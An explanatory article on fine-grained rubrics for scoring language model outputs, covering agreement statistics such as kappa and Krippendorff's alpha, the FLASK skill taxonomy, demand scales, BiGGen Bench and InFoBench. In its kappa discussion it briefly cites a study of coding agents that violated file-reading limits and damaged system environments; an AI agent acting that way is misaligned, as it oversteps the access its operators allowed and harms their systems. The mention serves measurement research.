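# Fine-grained rubrics for evaluating language model responses: skill-specific and instance-specific scoring and its reliability

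## Scoring rubrics and the measures of agreement between graders

A rubric is a written set of criteria for grading a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays and oral presentations, and researchers now use them to grade open-ended text from language models, which often has no answer key. The grader may be a person or another language model, called an LLM judge (or "autorater" in some papers). A fine-grained rubric replaces one overall mark with several narrower judgments. Its advocates claim that graders then agree more with each other, that LLM judges agree more with human graders, and that the scores rank models more accurately. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, and researchers test them with different statistics.

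### One email, scored three ways

Suppose a user writes: "Draft a polite email asking my landlord to fix the leaking kitchen tap. Mention that I first reported it on 3 March, and stay under 100 words." The model returns a polite, fluent email of 130 words that describes the leak and asks for a repair but leaves out the date.

In holistic scoring, a grader weighs everything about a response at once and gives it a single score. A grader asked "How good is this response, from 1 to 5?" might give the email a 4. This rubric is also general, because the same question could be used to grade a sonnet or a tax calculation. Another grader who minds the missing date more might give the email a 2, and a reader couldn't tell from the two scores alone why they differ.

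Alternatively, the grader can choose from a set of reusable rubrics, one for each ability, according to what the task calls for. The email calls for tone, conciseness and completeness, but not mathematical reasoning. Each of these skill-specific rubrics has its own scale, so the email might get 5 for tone, 2 for conciseness and 3 for completeness. FLASK, an evaluation scheme with a fixed list of skills, works in roughly this way. This kind of scoring is analytic, meaning that the grader scores each criterion separately. A criterion is a single requirement or failing.

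Or somebody writes a checklist for this prompt and uses it for no other, which makes it an instance-specific rubric:

- The email says that the kitchen tap leaks. Met.
- It asks the landlord to repair the tap. Met.
- It gives 3 March as the date of the first report. Not met.
- It has fewer than 100 words. Not met.
- Its tone is polite. Met.

Each "met" or "not met" is a verdict, though on other rubrics a verdict can be a level on a scale. With equal weights, the email scores 3 out of 5. Two graders could hardly disagree about the date or the word count, but they could disagree about whether the email is polite. "Polite" is as open to interpretation here as on any other rubric, so tying a rubric to one prompt doesn't make every criterion precise. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, also uses instance-specific rubrics, written by physicians.

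### The classroom vocabulary

The word "rubric" comes from *ruber*, Latin for red. Medieval monks began each major section of a copied book with a large red letter, and "rubric" came to mean the heading. In the ASCD article *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), the testing scholar James Popham wrote that specialists who scored students' compositions had begun using the word for their scoring rules a couple of decades earlier. He says a rubric has criteria, a description of each level of quality, and a scoring strategy, which is either holistic or analytic. Brookhart, in *How to Create and Use Rubrics for Formative Assessment and Grading* (2013), defines a rubric as a coherent set of criteria for student work that describes levels of quality. The landlord checklist barely fits that definition, since "met" and "not met" don't describe levels of quality, but AI researchers call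 such checklists rubrics too.

Educators also distinguish general from task-specific rubrics. A chapter from the education publisher Corwin shows the difference with a mathematics exercise in which students interpret a graph. Under the task-specific rubric, a top answer states that Maria rides her bike to school and Gordon walks, while under the general rubric it interprets information from the graph correctly.

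Popham thought task-specific criteria made scoring faster and agreement between scorers much more likely. He also thought them nearly worthless for teaching, because teachers need criteria that capture the skill rather than what a student should write in response to one picture of a vacuum bottle. The article offers no data for the claim about agreement, but the same trade-off recurs in later research on language models. More specific criteria may improve agreement between graders but measure something narrower than intended.

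### Two changes inside "finer"

Replacing one overall mark with the landlord checklist splits the judgment into parts and ties those parts to the task, though either change can be made without the other. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) adopt Brookhart's terms and call the first change, from holistic to analytic, a change in "decomposition level" and the second, from general to task-specific, a change in "generality level."

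| | Wording that fits any task | Wording that fits this task |
|---|---|---|
| **One score** | How good is this response, 1 to 5? | How well does this email ask for the tap repair, with the date and within the word limit, 1 to 5? |
| **Separate scores** | Tone, 1 to 5; conciseness, 1 to 5; completeness, 1 to 5 | Gives 3 March: met or not met; under 100 words: met or not met |

Skill-specific rubrics belong in the bottom left cell, although someone selects them to suit the task. "Granularity" usually covers both splitting a score into separate criteria and tying those criteria to the task, which makes studies hard to interpret. In InfoBench, one of the datasets that Huynh and colleagues use, human experts gave each response one score from 1 to 5 under a general rubric and also answered yes-or-no questions specific to each instruction. If agreement differs between the two methods, the cause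 could be the splitting, the tie to the task, or the move from five levels to two. Their essay data come closer to isolating the effect of splitting, since both the holistic and the analytic rubrics are general for two of the three essay prompts. However, the criteria still don't quite match, because the analytic rubrics include writing conventions, which the holistic rubrics tell graders to ignore.

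### Agreement with whom, and about what

Agreement between graders can mean four things. Two people may independently reach the same verdicts on the same emails, or two LLM judges may do so. An LLM judge may match the verdicts of people, which researchers usually call human agreement. A single judge may also match its own earlier verdicts when run again on the same emails, which is called test-retest reliability, or stability. Agreement between different graders, human or model, is inter-rater reliability. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), a paper from communication research, calls this reproducibility and considers it a stronger test than stability. It requires that the graders share the same instructions, work independently, and be replaceable by similar graders.

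All four can be high even when the score captures the wrong quality. Validity is the degree to which a score captures the quality it should. Hallgren (2012) points out in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, a tutorial for psychologists, that an instrument can have good reliability but poor validity. Two graders who only counted words would agree perfectly about the landlord email without judging whether it was good.

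An LLM judge can give consistent verdicts that depend partly on the order of the responses. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 models choose the better of two responses and ran 16 of them repeatedly on the same pairs. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had a near-perfect test-retest reliability of 0.992 but a position bias of 0.192. Position bias is how far the first-placed response's win rate is from 0.5 when the judge sees every pair in both orders, so one position won about 69% of the time.

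Agreement with people doesn't establish validity either, because people can share a preference for a fluent wrong answer. Norman and colleagues compared judges on MT-Bench, which labels the chatbot answer human experts preferred, and on JudgeBench, which labels the objectively correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-best agreement of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and the second-worst on JudgeBench.

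### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It is easy to compute but can be misleading, because graders who ignore the responses will still agree some of the time. In Hallgren's example, two coders who each label 10% of people "depressed" at random agree on 82% of the people.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

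κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if both graders kept their overall rates of "met" and "not met" but gave their verdicts independently. Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

In a hypothetical set of 100 verdicts, two graders agree on "met" for 70 and "not met" for 10. They disagree on the other 20, half in each direction.

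| | B: met | B: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: met** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **A: not met** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Observed agreement is (70 + 10) / 100 = 0.80. Each grader marks "met" 80% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. This is "fair" on the widely used scale of Landis and Koch (1977). Under Klaus Krippendorff's stricter cut-offs, a researcher would discount any conclusion that rests on a value below 0.67.

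J. M. Bland's *Cohen's Kappa*, a set of teaching notes from the University of York, contains the same table with the labels reversed and adds a lazy third observer. With the labels used here, this grader marks every response "met". Grader A said "met" 80 times, so the two agree on 80% of verdicts, the same as A and B. Chance agreement is also 0.80, so kappa is zero, which distinguishes the lazy grader from B.

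Correcting for chance makes kappa depend on how often the criterion is met. Had A and B agreed on 40 "met" and 40 "not met", with the same 20 disagreements, kappa would have been 0.60. The University at Buffalo's *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* warns students planning a reliability study that, with percent agreement constant, kappa falls as one category comes to dominate. Bland's notes derive the effect from a simple model in which each grader is right with the same probability on every item. If that probability is 95%, the two graders agree on 90.5% of items regardless of how many responses truly meet the criterion, but kappa is 0.81 if half of the responses meet it and 0.45 if 95% do.

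A criterion that nearly every response meets, or that hardly any response meets, tends to produce high agreement but low kappa. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this pattern in 1990, and it is common. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters reached 97% agreement on one item, but the multi-rater kappa was 0.027. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), 78.6% of the scores on one rating scale matched exactly and all were within one point, but kappa was −0.11. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared a Gemini judge with human labels of coding agents' misconduct. Kappa was 0.85 for violations of file-reading limits but −0.01 for damage to the system environment, which the agents rarely caused.

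Some of these low values may reflect real disagreement. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three LLM judges agreed on most answers in one category because they nearly always marked it "false", but their kappa was low. The authors conclude that the judges did not agree on which answers deserved the label. Both this reading and the view that the low kappa is an artefact have some merit. With only a handful of positive cases, the data can't show whether a grader would recognise one.

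Splitting an overall judgment into fine-grained criteria produces some that almost every response passes (for example, that the email says the tap leaks), and kappa on those can drop even though nobody has graded worse. Pooling verdicts across criteria can instead raise kappa. Suppose that two graders assign verdicts at random, each choosing "met" 90% of the time on one criterion and 10% of the time on another. Kappa is zero on each criterion but 0.64 when the two are pooled in equal numbers, only because both graders treat one criterion as easy and the other as hard. A pooled figure should therefore be reported alongside the kappa for each criterion. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), the average kappa between three LLM judges and a human consensus was 0.66, but individual values ranged from 0.34 to 1.00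 depending on the judge and the criterion.

Some researchers drop kappa when one category dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) instead reports raw agreement, Gwet's AC1 and PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa). For two categories, PABAK is 2Pₒ − 1, which gives 0.60 both for graders A and B and for A and the lazy grader. PABAK is therefore steadier than kappa, but it doesn't distinguish B from the lazy grader as kappa does. Printing the four counts of the table would let readers compute whichever measure they trust.

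Correcting for chance doesn't always explain a large gap between percent agreement and kappa. Norman and colleagues found a gap of 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge on MT-Bench and attribute it to the chance correction, but the correction is too small to account for it. With their estimate of chance agreement, one third, an observed agreement of 0.85 gives a kappa of about 0.78, and they report about 0.48. Ties probably explain much of the difference, because the paper's percent agreement leaves out the comparisons that the human experts called a tie.

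### Scales, rankings and rare verdicts

On a five-point scale, unweighted kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when ratings are close, and the choice of weights greatly affects the result. In Bland's notes, a doctor's and a health visitor's ratings of 366 patients' health have a kappa of 0.13 without weights, 0.23 when the penalty grows with the distance between the ratings, and 0.35 when it grows with the square of the distance.

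Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of graders, several types of scale, and missing ratings. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Hayes and Krippendorff prefer it to kappa partly because kappa calculates chance agreement from each grader's own distribution of ratings, so a systematic difference between graders can raise the score. In the worked table, kappa would rise from 0.375 to 0.41 if all 20 disagreements were cases where A said "met" and B did not. Hayes and Krippendorff illustrate alpha with five people rating the tone of 40 news articles on a four-point scale, with 41 of the 200 ratings missing. Alpha is 0.76 if the four points are treated as ordered and 0.48 if they are treated as unrelated categories, because most disagreements were only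 one step apart.

The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores. It splits the variation in scores into real differences between the responses, differences in how strict the graders are, and error, and it reports the first part as a share. Its two main versions measure consistency and absolute agreement, and *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains when to use each. If one grader always scores exactly one point lower than another, their consistency is perfect but their absolute agreement is not. Consistency is enough for picking the best responses, but applying a pass mark requires absolute agreement.

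Rank correlations measure only how similarly graders order the responses. Spearman's is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks. Kendall's tau compares how many pairs of responses two graders put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders. Huynh and colleagues chose tau over kappa because LLM judges tend to use a scale differently from people, bunching or shifting their scores, which doesn't affect tau. Two graders can therefore have a high rank correlation and still disagree on many verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric grading, had two LLM judges grade reports from three AI research systems. Across questions, the two judges' scores had Spearman correlations of 0.54 to 0.82. On single criteria, the judges agreed 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53.

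Macro F1 treats one grader, normally the human, as correct. For each possible verdict, it combines precision (how many of the judge's "not met" verdicts are right) and recall (how many of the true "not met" cases the judge finds) into an F1 score. It then averages these scores with equal weight, however rare some verdicts are, which helps catch judges that miss uncommon failings. With grader A treated as correct, B has a macro F1 of 0.69 and the lazy grader 0.44, though both match A on 80% of verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch found that a Gemini judge classifying the length of chatbot replies was right 81% of the time but identified only 14% of the replies that were too long.

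## Skill taxonomies: scoring a response on the abilities its task calls for

Tone, conciseness and completeness suited the landlord email but would be poor criteria for a tax calculation. To score responses by skill, an evaluator needs a skill taxonomy, which is a list of abilities with a rubric for each, and a way to choose the abilities a given task requires. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *FLASK*, built such a taxonomy for general-purpose chatbots and compared it with a single overall score. They concluded that finer scoring makes evaluation more reliable, but their results only partly support this.

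### FLASK's twelve skills

Ye and colleagues started from a categorisation that Anna Rogers and colleagues had made for question answering and reading comprehension. They ended up with four abilities, split into 12 skills:

- **Logical thinking:** logical correctness (whether the final answer is right), logical robustness (whether the steps avoid contradictions and cover edge cases) and logical efficiency (whether any steps are redundant).
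- **Background knowledge:** factuality and commonsense understanding.
- **Problem handling:** comprehension (whether the response does what the instruction required), insightfulness (originality), completeness (breadth and detail of explanation) and metacognition (whether the model admits uncertainty and its own limits).
- **User alignment:** readability, conciseness and harmlessness.

A grader who goes by the skill names alone will score something different from a grader who reads the definitions. Under these definitions, the missing date in the landlord email counts against comprehension rather than completeness, because the user asked for it. The broken word limit also counts against comprehension rather than conciseness, because FLASK's conciseness is about unnecessary information.

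The team collected 1,740 English instructions from 122 datasets (an appendix gives 1,700 and 120), for tasks ranging from school mathematics to haiku writing. Each instruction has a reference answer. If the source dataset had none, they used a response from the judge model, normally GPT-4, so GPT-4 graded other models against its own answer on some tasks.

### Choosing the skills for each task

GPT-4 also picked the three most essential skills for each instruction, using the instruction, the reference answer and descriptions of all 12 skills. When the number of skills wasn't fixed, it picked skills such as readability and comprehension for nearly every instruction. The researchers shuffled the descriptions each time because their order affected GPT-4's choices.

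GPT-4 then assigned each instruction to one of ten domains and rated its difficulty from 1 to 5 by how specialised the required knowledge is. For example, asking what a second-year college student is called is level 1, and asking whether a nightclub manager is guilty of manslaughter is level 5.

Human labelers checked these labels for 200 of the instructions. They accepted 95.22% of the skill labels and 81.32% of the domain labels, and their difficulty ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.774 with GPT-4's. The labelers' agreement with each other on difficulty, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.540.

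The 95.22% figure is limited evidence because labelers could reject a skill that GPT-4 proposed but couldn't add one it missed. The figure is close to precision, as described earlier for macro F1, and nobody measured recall. The limit of three skills also guarantees omissions on any task that needs four or more. Labelers may also accept a plausible suggestion that they wouldn't have made themselves.

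### Scoring the response

The grader, a person or an LLM judge, sees the instruction, the reference answer, the response and the rubrics for the three chosen skills. Each rubric describes five levels. For comprehension, a response gets a 4 if it is relevant but misses minor requirements, and a 3 if some of its major points are irrelevant or miss requirements. The landlord email could get either score, because the rubric leaves the grader to decide whether the date is minor.

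An LLM judge writes feedback on each skill and then gives all three scores in the same reply. The prompt includes an instruction to keep the scores "orthogonal", meaning that a fault in one skill shouldn't lower the score for another. This instruction is the only safeguard against a good or bad general impression affecting all three scores. Scoring each skill in a separate run might also help prevent this.

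Ye and colleagues average each model's scores by skill, domain or difficulty. Vicuna 13B, an open model trained on GPT-3.5's conversations, averaged 4.65 for readability and 2.57 for logical correctness, while GPT-3.5 averaged 4.86 and 3.77. Vicuna wrote almost as clearly as GPT-3.5 but got far more answers wrong, a difference that a single average would hide. The scores depend on the judge. When Claude replaced GPT-4 as judge, the open models scored much closer to the proprietary ones on logical thinking and factuality, though human labelers had found a large gap.

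### Does skill-level scoring bring judges closer to people?

For the main reliability test, ten students at KAIST, a South Korean university, scored responses from GPT-3.5, Bard, Vicuna 13B and Alpaca 13B to 200 instructions. Three students labeled each instruction. LLM judges scored the same responses both with FLASK's skill rubrics and with a single overall score from 1 to 5. The judges had the reference answer in both cases.

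| Judge | Method | Spearman | Kendall's tau | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | One score | 0.360 | 0.267 | 0.450 |
| GPT-3.5 | FLASK | 0.424 | 0.330 | 0.449 |
| Claude | One score | 0.352 | 0.264 | 0.391 |
| Claude | FLASK | 0.432 | 0.334 | 0.458 |
| GPT-4 | One score | 0.641 | 0.495 | 0.673 |
| GPT-4 | FLASK | 0.680 | 0.541 | 0.732 |
| GPT-4 | FLASK without the reference answer | 0.516 | 0.429 | 0.566 |
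| GPT-4 | FLASK without written reasons | 0.634 | 0.523 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4 | FLASK without the rubric text | 0.646 | 0.512 | 0.696 |

When GPT-4 scored each skill separately instead of giving one overall score, its Spearman correlation with human scores rose from 0.641 to 0.680. Removing the reference answer lowered the correlation by 0.164, while removing the rubric text lowered it by only 0.034, to 0.646. Scoring by skill therefore raised the correlation very little unless the judge also had a description of each score level.

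Even the rise of 0.039 is hard to interpret, because the comparison put the single score at a disadvantage. People had scored each response on three skills, so the researchers copied the judge's one score to all three before computing the correlation. Suppose people gave the landlord email 5, 2 and 3. A judge that gave it an overall 3 would be close to their average, but the copied scores would be wrong on two of the three skills.

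The handicap depends on how much the human scores vary within a response. The best possible copied score is the human average for that response. If B is the variance between responses' average scores and W is the variance within responses, this average has a Pearson correlation of √(B / (B + W)) with the individual scores. When half of the variance lies within responses, a single score can reach a correlation of at most 0.71.

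Pooling the skills raises FLASK's correlation with human scores in another way. Readability scores are nearly always high and logical scores are often low, so a judge gains some correlation just by reproducing that pattern, without telling good responses from bad ones. Pooling easy and hard criteria raised kappa in the same way. This effect would explain why GPT-4's pooled Pearson correlation with people is 0.732, although the plain average of its correlations on the 12 skills is 0.667. A fairer test would average each response's skill scores and compare the result with an overall human score, but FLASK's data don't allow this because the labelers never gave overall scores.

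The other results are mixed too. The rank correlations rose with all three judges, but the Pearson correlation with GPT-3.5 as judge did not (0.450 and 0.449). The results table has no confidence intervals, and all scores come from only 200 instructions. BiGGen Bench, a later benchmark, produced a contrary result for skill-level criteria.

The four models are also old, all dating from mid-2023. Both the human raters and GPT-4 rated Alpaca worst on most skills, and a judge can achieve much of its correlation with human scores by spotting an obviously weak model. We therefore can't tell from FLASK how much skill rubrics help with stronger models, whose mistakes are harder to find, or with stronger judges.

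### Agreement among the labelers

Ye and colleagues measured agreement separately for each skill. The first two columns of figures in the table below give Krippendorff's alpha among three people and among three runs of GPT-4 with some randomness in its output, respectively. The last column gives the Pearson correlation between the people's scores and GPT-4's. The skills are listed from highest to lowest agreement among people.

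| Skill | Three people | Three GPT-4 runs | People and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical correctness | 0.730 | 0.925 | 0.896 |
| Metacognition | 0.581 | 0.823 | 0.827 |
| Logical robustness | 0.569 | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Commonsense understanding | 0.562 | 0.860 | 0.816 |
| Harmlessness | 0.552 | 0.738 | 0.755 |
| Logical efficiency | 0.500 | 0.776 | 0.640 |
| Completeness | 0.467 | 0.794 | 0.656 |
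| Factuality | 0.424 | 0.784 | 0.747 |
| Insightfulness | 0.363 | 0.685 | 0.587 |
| Comprehension | 0.296 | 0.803 | 0.575 |
| Conciseness | 0.296 | 0.656 | 0.507 |
| Readability | 0.089 | 0.329 | 0.223 |
| Overall | 0.488 | 0.835 | 0.732 |

Logical correctness is the only skill on which agreement among human raters passes Krippendorff's cut-off of 0.67. A reference answer also helps most on this skill, since the grader can compare final answers. Agreement on comprehension, the skill GPT-4 assigned most often, is only 0.296.

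Agreement between people on readability is close to chance, with an alpha of 0.089. Part of the reason may be that nearly all the responses are readable. In the full evaluation, GPT-4 gave all eight models an average readability score between 4.57 and 4.86, and alpha, like kappa, falls when most ratings are the same. That can't be the whole explanation, because harmlessness scores are about as high and agreement on them reached 0.552. Ye and colleagues think readability and conciseness are more subjective.

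GPT-4's 0.835 is test-retest reliability, because the same model graded each time. When GPT-3.5, Claude and GPT-4 graded the same responses, alpha was 0.471, about the same as among human graders. Agreement was lowest on logical robustness (0.339), where the three models' abilities differ widely.

These figures don't show that skill rubrics make people agree more, because the labelers didn't also score any responses holistically.

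### FLASK-Hard and the verbosity test

FLASK-Hard consists of 89 of the instructions labeled expert-level, such as finding a checkmate or solving advanced mathematics problems. GPT-4 wrote up to five subquestions for each instruction, each tied to one of the skills chosen for that instruction, and the researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant ones by hand. The subquestions serve as an instance-specific rubric, and the judge scores each from 1 to 5 rather than marking it "met" or "not met".

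Scores were lower with these checklists than with the skill rubrics. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the checklists' more specific requirements, but the scoring scale may also have contributed. On the checklists, a response as good as the reference answer gets a 4, and only a better one gets a 5. On the skill rubric for logical correctness, a completely accurate answer gets a 5.

The researchers used FLASK-Hard to test for verbosity bias, the tendency of LLM judges to prefer longer responses. They had GPT-3.5 make its own responses wordier while keeping the content, then counted how often the judge gave both versions the same score. The judge did so least often when it gave one overall score, more often when it used skill rubrics, and most often when it used the checklists.

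This is the best evidence in FLASK for instance-specific rubrics, but the comparison is again biased towards the finer ones. The researchers excluded completeness and conciseness, which should change with length, from the fine-grained scores. They couldn't remove these qualities from the overall score, whose prompt tells the judge to consider "depth" and "level of detail". Some of the changes in the overall score may therefore have been correct.

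An unchanged score isn't necessarily accurate, since a judge that gave every response a 1 would pass the test perfectly. GPT-3.5 averaged only 2.30 for logical correctness on these tasks under the skill rubric, so many of its answers were probably wrong in both versions, and their scores had little room to fall. Ye and colleagues didn't test whether the checklists brought the judge closer to human graders. They used the checklists only on the hard subset because of the cost of writing and checking the subquestions.

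### Finding skills in data

One research team chose FLASK's 12 skills, and expected that later models might require new ones. Some researchers have since tried to extract skills from the tasks themselves. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024), a strong model solves each benchmark question step by step and names the skill behind every step, at several levels of detail. The researchers then group questions from different benchmarks that share a skill and compute a model's accuracy on each group. Narrow skills are more informative, but broad ones give steadier estimates because they cover more questions. Small samples are also a problem for FLASK's hard subset, where 89 instructions have to cover 12 skills.

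*EvalTree* (2025) arranges a benchmark's questions in a tree of capabilities, from broad to narrow, to find branches where a model does badly.

Other researchers start from the scores. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden variables behind many correlated scores, to a table of many models' results on many tasks. This produced eight factors, though the researchers don't regard eight as the one correct number. Two language models helped to name the factors by summarising the tasks that weighed most heavily on each. The names include "Long-document comprehension" and "Precision & fidelity".

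A list of skills can also come from psychology. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) lists 91 subskills in 14 domains, drawn from textbooks and 50 years of literature on human cognition. The researchers had to write rules against false matches, because engineers use words like "attention" and "memory" for parts of a model that have little to do with what the words mean in psychology.

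### Rating the task instead of the response

The factors that a factor analysis finds depend on which models and tasks it includes. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) mention two earlier analyses of language models in the supplement to their *Nature* article, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. One analysis found three factors, and the other found a single general factor. For the article itself, they fixed the list of abilities in advance and wrote rubrics for how much of each ability a task demands.

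The 18 scales include logical reasoning, verbal expression, knowledge of natural sciences and "mind modelling", which means working out what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0, where the task doesn't require the ability, to "5+". GPT-4o rated 16,108 tasks from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody has moved might be rated 4 for mind modelling and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

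FLASK only records whether a skill is among the three most important for a task. A demand scale also records how much of the skill the task needs, and its levels are meant to be comparable with those on other scales. As a rule of thumb, a task's level is the lowest number *l* for which a random group of 10^*l* people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who can solve it. Zhou and colleagues define the level as the highest such number, but that can't be right, because a larger group can only be more likely to include a solver. By the corrected definition, between about 0.3% and 3% of people can solve a level 3 task. Nobody has calibrated the scales by giving the tasks to groups of that size.

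Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on a scale by fitting a curve to its success rate at each level. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. To keep other demands from interfering, they use only the tasks on which no other demand is higher than the one they are measuring.

This addresses a weakness of averages, which change with the mix of easy and hard tasks. In the preprint of the article, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) estimated the natural science ability of Llama 3.1 405B at 4.3, from tasks on which it was right 62% of the time. If they had repeated the hardest tasks 500 times, the model's accuracy would have dropped below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. FLASK's skill averages do change with the mix of tasks, although its difficulty labels let a reader compare models at each difficulty level.

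The scales also show that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to the skills it tests. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation. By Zhou and colleagues' criteria, its tasks vary too little in how much relevant knowledge and quantitative reasoning they require, so they can't measure those abilities and mostly distinguish models by how well they pick out details from a text.

However, the method uses only one verdict for each response, correct or incorrect. It can explain why a model probably failed a task, but it cannot record that the landlord email is polite but leaves out the date. It therefore complements a rubric for responses rather than replacing it. The current tasks are also becoming too easy for the most capable models. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a forum post that applies the scales to newer models, notes that none of the questions is above level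 5, which weakens the estimates for those models.

### How researchers check skill labels

The simplest check is to ask whether a proposed label fits, as FLASK's labelers did. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* used models as checkers and mixed in randomly drawn skills to make sure the checkers didn't accept everything. They rarely accepted the random skills, which rules out a checker that approves any label. But a random skill is usually easy to reject, and the test doesn't cover harder distinctions, such as telling comprehension from completeness.

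Zhou and colleagues had five members of their team independently rate 900 task examples, 50 for each scale, with three people on each example. They then met to settle the larger disagreements and took a majority vote on the rest. Their agreement before the meeting averaged 0.83 on an index called r_WG, and GPT-4o's agreement with the final ratings averaged 0.86.

These values aren't comparable with FLASK's alphas. The index, r_WG, is 1 − s²/σ², where s² is the variance of the ratings for an item and σ² is the variance expected if raters picked levels at random with equal probability. With six levels, σ² is about 2.9, so two raters who are one level apart on an item still score 0.83. Kappa and alpha fall when most ratings are the same, but r_WG doesn't, because its estimate of chance agreement doesn't depend on how often raters use each level. The raters were also colleagues on the project,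 so their agreement doesn't show that outsiders using the same rubrics would agree as closely.

Another approach is to test whether the labels predict a model's performance on new questions. *EvalTree* identifies a model's strengths and weaknesses on one set of questions, then measures the model's accuracy on other questions of the same kinds, in one case moving from the MATH benchmark to CollegeMath. Labels that fit only the original questions would fail this test, even if human readers found them plausible.

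Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict from the demand ratings whether a given language model would solve a task. Its accuracy is how often it gave a higher chance of success to a task the language model solved than to one it failed, so guessing would score 0.5. It averaged 0.84 on tasks like those in its training data, 0.81 on new kinds of tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. On the new kinds of tasks, it did better than a fine-tuned Llama model that was given the questions themselves (0.79). These results support the ratings more strongly than agreement between raters does, because whether a language model solves a task doesn't depend on the raters' opinions.

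Finer distinctions added little to these predictions. The full set of 19 dimensions consists of the 18 scales and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. When Zhou and colleagues merged them into 11 broader dimensions, for instance by combining three kinds of metacognition, the scores were 0.825, 0.797 and 0.745. With only six of the original dimensions, the scores were 0.811, 0.784 and 0.742.

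## Rubrics that experts write for a single task

FLASK's instance-specific checklists covered only 89 instructions. Other teams have since built benchmarks in which every task has its own rubric, mostly written by people. The rubric is a five-level scale in BiGGen Bench, a list of yes-or-no questions in InFoBench, and a set of criteria worth positive or negative points in HealthBench.

### BiGGen Bench: five levels for each task

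*The BIGGEN BENCH* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025) tests nine capabilities: instruction following, grounding (sticking to the material supplied), reasoning, planning, refinement, safety, theory of mind, tool usage and multilingual ability. It has 77 tasks and 765 instances. Each instance has a prompt, a reference answer, and a rubric with one main question and a description of each score from 1 to 5. In one instance, Emma has built a castle of blocks and her younger brother Max is watching. The grader scores how well the response predicts that Emma will use Max's past experience to talk him out of breaking the castle.

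BiGGen Bench uses criteria specific to each task, but the grader gives each response only one score, even when a grading question contains more than one requirement. For a prompt about improving one's writing, for example, the grader must decide whether the response is creative and whether it includes a metaphor from nature.

Eighteen coauthors each wrote 25 instances across five tasks for one capability, while ten native speakers wrote the multilingual instances. The first author removed tasks that were mostly confusing or too easy, which left 385 instances. The researchers then doubled the number by giving GPT-4 the handwritten instances as examples. GPT-4 produced five candidates for each new instance, and the researchers kept the one with the lowest similarity score to avoid near-copies. Since an instance includes its rubric, about half of the rubrics apparently began as GPT-4 drafts.

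Two of the paper's coauthors then checked each instance, judging whether it fitted the task, how difficult it was, and whether the reference answer and the rubric were good enough. They rated each rubric only as "good" or "bad". The team revised an instance if one reviewer objected and deleted it if both did. The team deleted only five of the 770 instances. According to the paper, each of the 18 reviewers checked 50 instances, which makes 900 reviews, fewer than the 1,540 needed to review every instance twice.

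Kim and colleagues also collected human scores to compare with those of LLM judges. Crowd workers scored 2,780 responses, four for each of the 695 instances outside the multilingual set, and the native speakers scored another 420. To qualify, crowd workers scored four test instances per capability, and their scores had to have a correlation of at least 0.6 with GPT-4's. Of 102 recruits, 27 went on to the main stage. The test was meant to exclude careless raters, and simulations confirmed that a rater who always scored close to 3 would fail. But it also excludes careful raters who disagree with GPT-4, which inflates later agreement between the human raters and GPT-4.

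### InFoBench: a question for each requirement

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits instructions into requirements and turns each into a yes-or-no question. It has 500 instructions and 2,250 questions. About half of the instructions come from earlier work and average fewer than three questions each. The other 248, the "hard set", average more than six. One subject expert wrote each of these instructions with its questions, and another checked them. The two experts revised them until both found the instruction natural and every question clear and limited to one requirement.

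One hard instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative. Each must begin with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and a two-sentence summary must follow. The experts turned this into eight questions, and any deviation gets a "no". If even one review has two sentences, the response fails the question about review length.

The eight questions overlap despite the second expert's check. Three concern whether the response has a summary, whether the summary has two sentences, and whether it captures the main points. A response without a summary fails all three and scores 5 out of 8, while one in which all ten reviews are too long fails only one question and scores 7. The summary counts for more because the experts split that part of the instruction into more questions, whether or not they thought it mattered more.

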